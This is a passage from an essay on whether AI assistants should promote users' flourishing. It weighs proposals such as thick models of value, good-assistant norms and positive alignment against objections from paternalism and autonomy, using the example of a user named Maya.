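Edelman and colleagues compare thick models to a grammar, which constrains what counts as a sentence without choosing what anyone says. They hope this avoids imposing one picture of the good life. The comparison is only partly convincing, since people often disagree about what counts as a value. Some of Maya's scrolling may be compulsive, and some may be how she keeps up with her sister. A model built to treat scrolling as addiction rules out the second possibility without her input. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

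### What would a good assistant do?

People can often recognise a good doctor or a good teacher without agreeing on what makes a life go well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI should likewise meet the standards of its role. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate what that ideal requires.

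They suggest that a good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants, or assume that they want the same things at work and at home. When a choice is hard because neither option is better, it helps the person make an informed decision without making it for them. It takes into account that people's values can matter more than their latest request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so if someone wants to hurt a colleague out of anger, it might refuse to help and try to dissuade them.

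Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already do something similar. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful the answers are, not which they would personally enjoy. Developers could therefore use existing methods to train systems on people's judgements about good assistance.

These norms give sensible guidance in ordinary cases. If Maya reaches for her phone at eleven at night, a good assistant might mention the book she was enjoying and then leave her alone. The norms are less helpful if she told the assistant in January to keep her off the phone even if she later asked it to stop. Holding her to that instruction might respect her values but override her autonomy.

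Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that preventing harm is only the minimum and that AI systems should support flourishing more actively, just as a doctor should promote health as well as treat disease. They would train models on conversations long enough for users' goals to develop, so that a model could learn when to resist a user's passing impulse that conflicts with the user's stated long-term goals.

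To keep this from being imposed on users, they distinguish guidance a user has consented to from goals someone else sets or enforces. One user could authorise a system to hold them to their long-term goals, and another could choose a system that simply follows instructions. They compare the first arrangement to hiring a lawyer, who knows more than the client but lets the client make the final decision.

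Laukkonen and colleagues report no experiment, but they suggest measuring whether people gain the skills to manage without the system. Suppose Maya reads every evening because her assistant reminds her. If she stops within a week when the reminders stop, she has only been relying on the assistant. If she no longer needs the reminders after six months, it has helped her develop. Current tests of whether AI supports flourishing mostly grade single answers, so they can't distinguish these cases.

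The approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Main evidence | Aim | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour latticing | Patterns in what someone does | Address the needs behind a task | The user, if the designer lets them edit insights and proposals |
| Controllable, explained recommendations | Stated wishes, plus behaviour | Help people act on desires they endorse, and understand them | The user |
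| Help with forming preferences | Responses to questions, examples and explanations | An informed choice | The user, by choosing among the options |
| Constructive alignment | Estimates of changing preferences and beliefs | Well-being, within limits on influence | Those who set the limits, and the user looking back |
| Thick models of value | Values and the reasons for them | AI and institutions that fit what people value | Individuals and communities, by giving reasons |
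| Norms for a good assistant | Judgements about good assistance | Help that suits the assistant's role | The people the system affects, by negotiation |
| Positive alignment | Long-term goals and research on flourishing | Flourishing that people direct themselves | Users and communities, by giving or withdrawing consent |

### The objection from paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their consent. In *On Liberty*, Mill held that an adult's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel them. But he thought a bystander could seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man didn't want to fall into the river.

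Mill's example helps show what an assistant may do. If Maya doesn't realise that her app plays the next video automatically to keep her watching, telling her corrects a factual mistake and leaves her to decide what to do about it. An assistant that hides the app on the grounds that novels are better for her isn't correcting a factual mistake.

Critics of paternalism have two worries. The first is that the system will misjudge what is good for someone, as Dawn did with the man who liked to cook. More data might reduce that risk. The second is that the decision isn't the system's to make, even if it judges correctly, and better data wouldn't resolve that.

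AI also changes the scale of the problem. The Cosmos Institute contrasts it with older "nudges", which steer people by arranging their options. A canteen that puts salad at eye level does so for everyone, and diners can see it and complain. A personalised feed adjusts to each user all day, so people find it harder to resist together. The Institute warns that such paternalism could come close to "soft totalitarianism". That is an exaggeration for an app people can delete, but less of one for a system that also handles their work, money and medical appointments.

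Defenders of nudges say that if people are going to watch the first film on a list anyway, it might as well be a good one. Some film has to come first, so a designer can't avoid influencing the choice. The Cosmos Institute answers that a good enough suggestion makes people less likely to stop and think. It cites no experiment, but the claim is plausible. This effect hardly matters for most films, because few people want to deliberate about every evening's entertainment, but it matters more when the suggestions concern a career or a marriage.

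Maya asked for help, so her consent answers much of the objection. That doesn't work for Ebenezer, who is obsessed with money, neglects his friends and has no wish to change. The only higher-order aim a system could support in his case is getting richer. A good friend would probably tell him once what he was missing, and an assistant could do the same. If it raised the matter every morning, or slowed down his spreadsheets to get him to go out to dinner, it would be treating him like a child. But an assistant that says nothing and helps him work through every weekend makes it easier for him to neglect his friends, so it isn't neutral either.

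### Can anyone optimise another person's flourishing?

The Cosmos Institute also defends a stronger claim, on which even a perfectly informed system would fail. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Flourishing is an activity, not a state that someone could be put into.
2. Part of that activity is directing one's own life.
3. Nobody can direct another person's life for them and leave it self-directed.
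4. So no outside system can optimise a person's flourishing.

This is different from the objection to paternalism, because it would apply even if Maya begged a system to make all her decisions. Suppose the system chose her books, friends and job, and chose well every time. She might be very content, but the system would have removed something that made her life worth living as her own.

A hedonist would reject the first premise, because hedonists think Maya's contentment is what matters. Anyone who agrees with Aristotle or Mill will find all three premises plausible. But the conclusion follows only if optimising someone's flourishing means doing the flourishing for them. A coach can't run a marathon for a runner, but can choose the training plan that gives the runner the best chance of finishing. Similarly, the argument shows that a system can't do someone's flourishing for them, but it doesn't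 rule out a system making that flourishing more likely.

The Cosmos Institute could reply that a coach works with the runner's decisions, whereas an optimiser tries to control them. Suppose an assistant can predict that Maya will decide to read if it asks her a certain question at half past nine. It asks, and she reads and enjoys it. The prediction alone doesn't make the decision any less hers, since her sister could probably have predicted it too. Why the question works matters more. If it reminds her of a book she cares about, and she would have felt free to say no, it appeals to her own reasons. If it works because she is tired and feels guilty at that hour, the assistant has bypassed those reasons.

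Designers might try to solve this by having the system optimise for autonomy as well, but they would need a way to measure it. A system that counted Maya's decisions would give her needless choices, and one that asked how free she felt could learn to make her feel free whether or not she was.

### Supplying conditions, options and questions

The Cosmos Institute thinks AI could help people live more wisely if they still deliberate for themselves. It compares good tools to a map, which helps travellers find their own way. An assistant could show people the paths they didn't take, introduce them to unfamiliar things, and point out where their commitments conflict. It should make its own influence visible, ask before doing anything that might alter their deeper commitments, and make it easy for them to leave and take their data elsewhere.

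Leaving the final decision to the person doesn't make the help neutral. In the experiment by Rahman, Sadek and Desai, even chatbots instructed only to help people think affected which values those people gave weight to. Offering options isn't neutral either, since an assistant that offers Maya three novels has left out the chess club.

Suppose Maya reads on 20 per cent of the evenings when her assistant says nothing, 50 per cent of those when it asks, "What did you want to do tonight?", and 10 per cent of those when it asks, "You sound tired. Shall I find something easy to watch?" She decides for herself in all three cases, so "let her decide" doesn't determine which the assistant should choose. Silence also influences her, because it leaves her with a feed that another company designed to hold her attention.

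Maya could settle this herself by choosing the question on a Sunday afternoon, when she is rested, and changing it whenever she likes. That works for aims she already has. For aims she doesn't have yet, designers could judge the assistant by how well she understands her choice afterwards, not by which choice she makes. If she tried reading for two months, decided it wasn't for her and could explain why, the assistant would have succeeded.

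This approach still favours one human potentiality, the capacity to reflect on how one lives, which Mill would have welcomed. Someone who would rather not examine how they spend their evenings could fairly object, and the assistant should let them switch the questions off. But favouring reflection commits designers to much less than favouring novels, because people who reflect can end up living very differently.

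An assistant for Maya could combine several of the proposals. It could tell her that she scrolls mostly after late meetings, show her the evidence and ask whether she agrees. It could offer her some first chapters and explain anything that puzzled her. When she asked it to keep her off her phone, it could suggest a rule that expires after a month and that she can cancel on any Sunday, but not at eleven at night. It could remind her less often as she came to need it less. If she told it one Sunday in March that she missed chatting with her sister in the evenings and wanted the rule to end, the assistant should end it.

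If Maya had never said she wanted to read, the assistant could do much less. It might occasionally put a short story among the videos, say why it was there, and stop if she wasn't interested. It could tell her that many people who took up reading were glad they had. But it would have to rely on a view of the good life she had never accepted if it steered her towards books because her life would be better with them.
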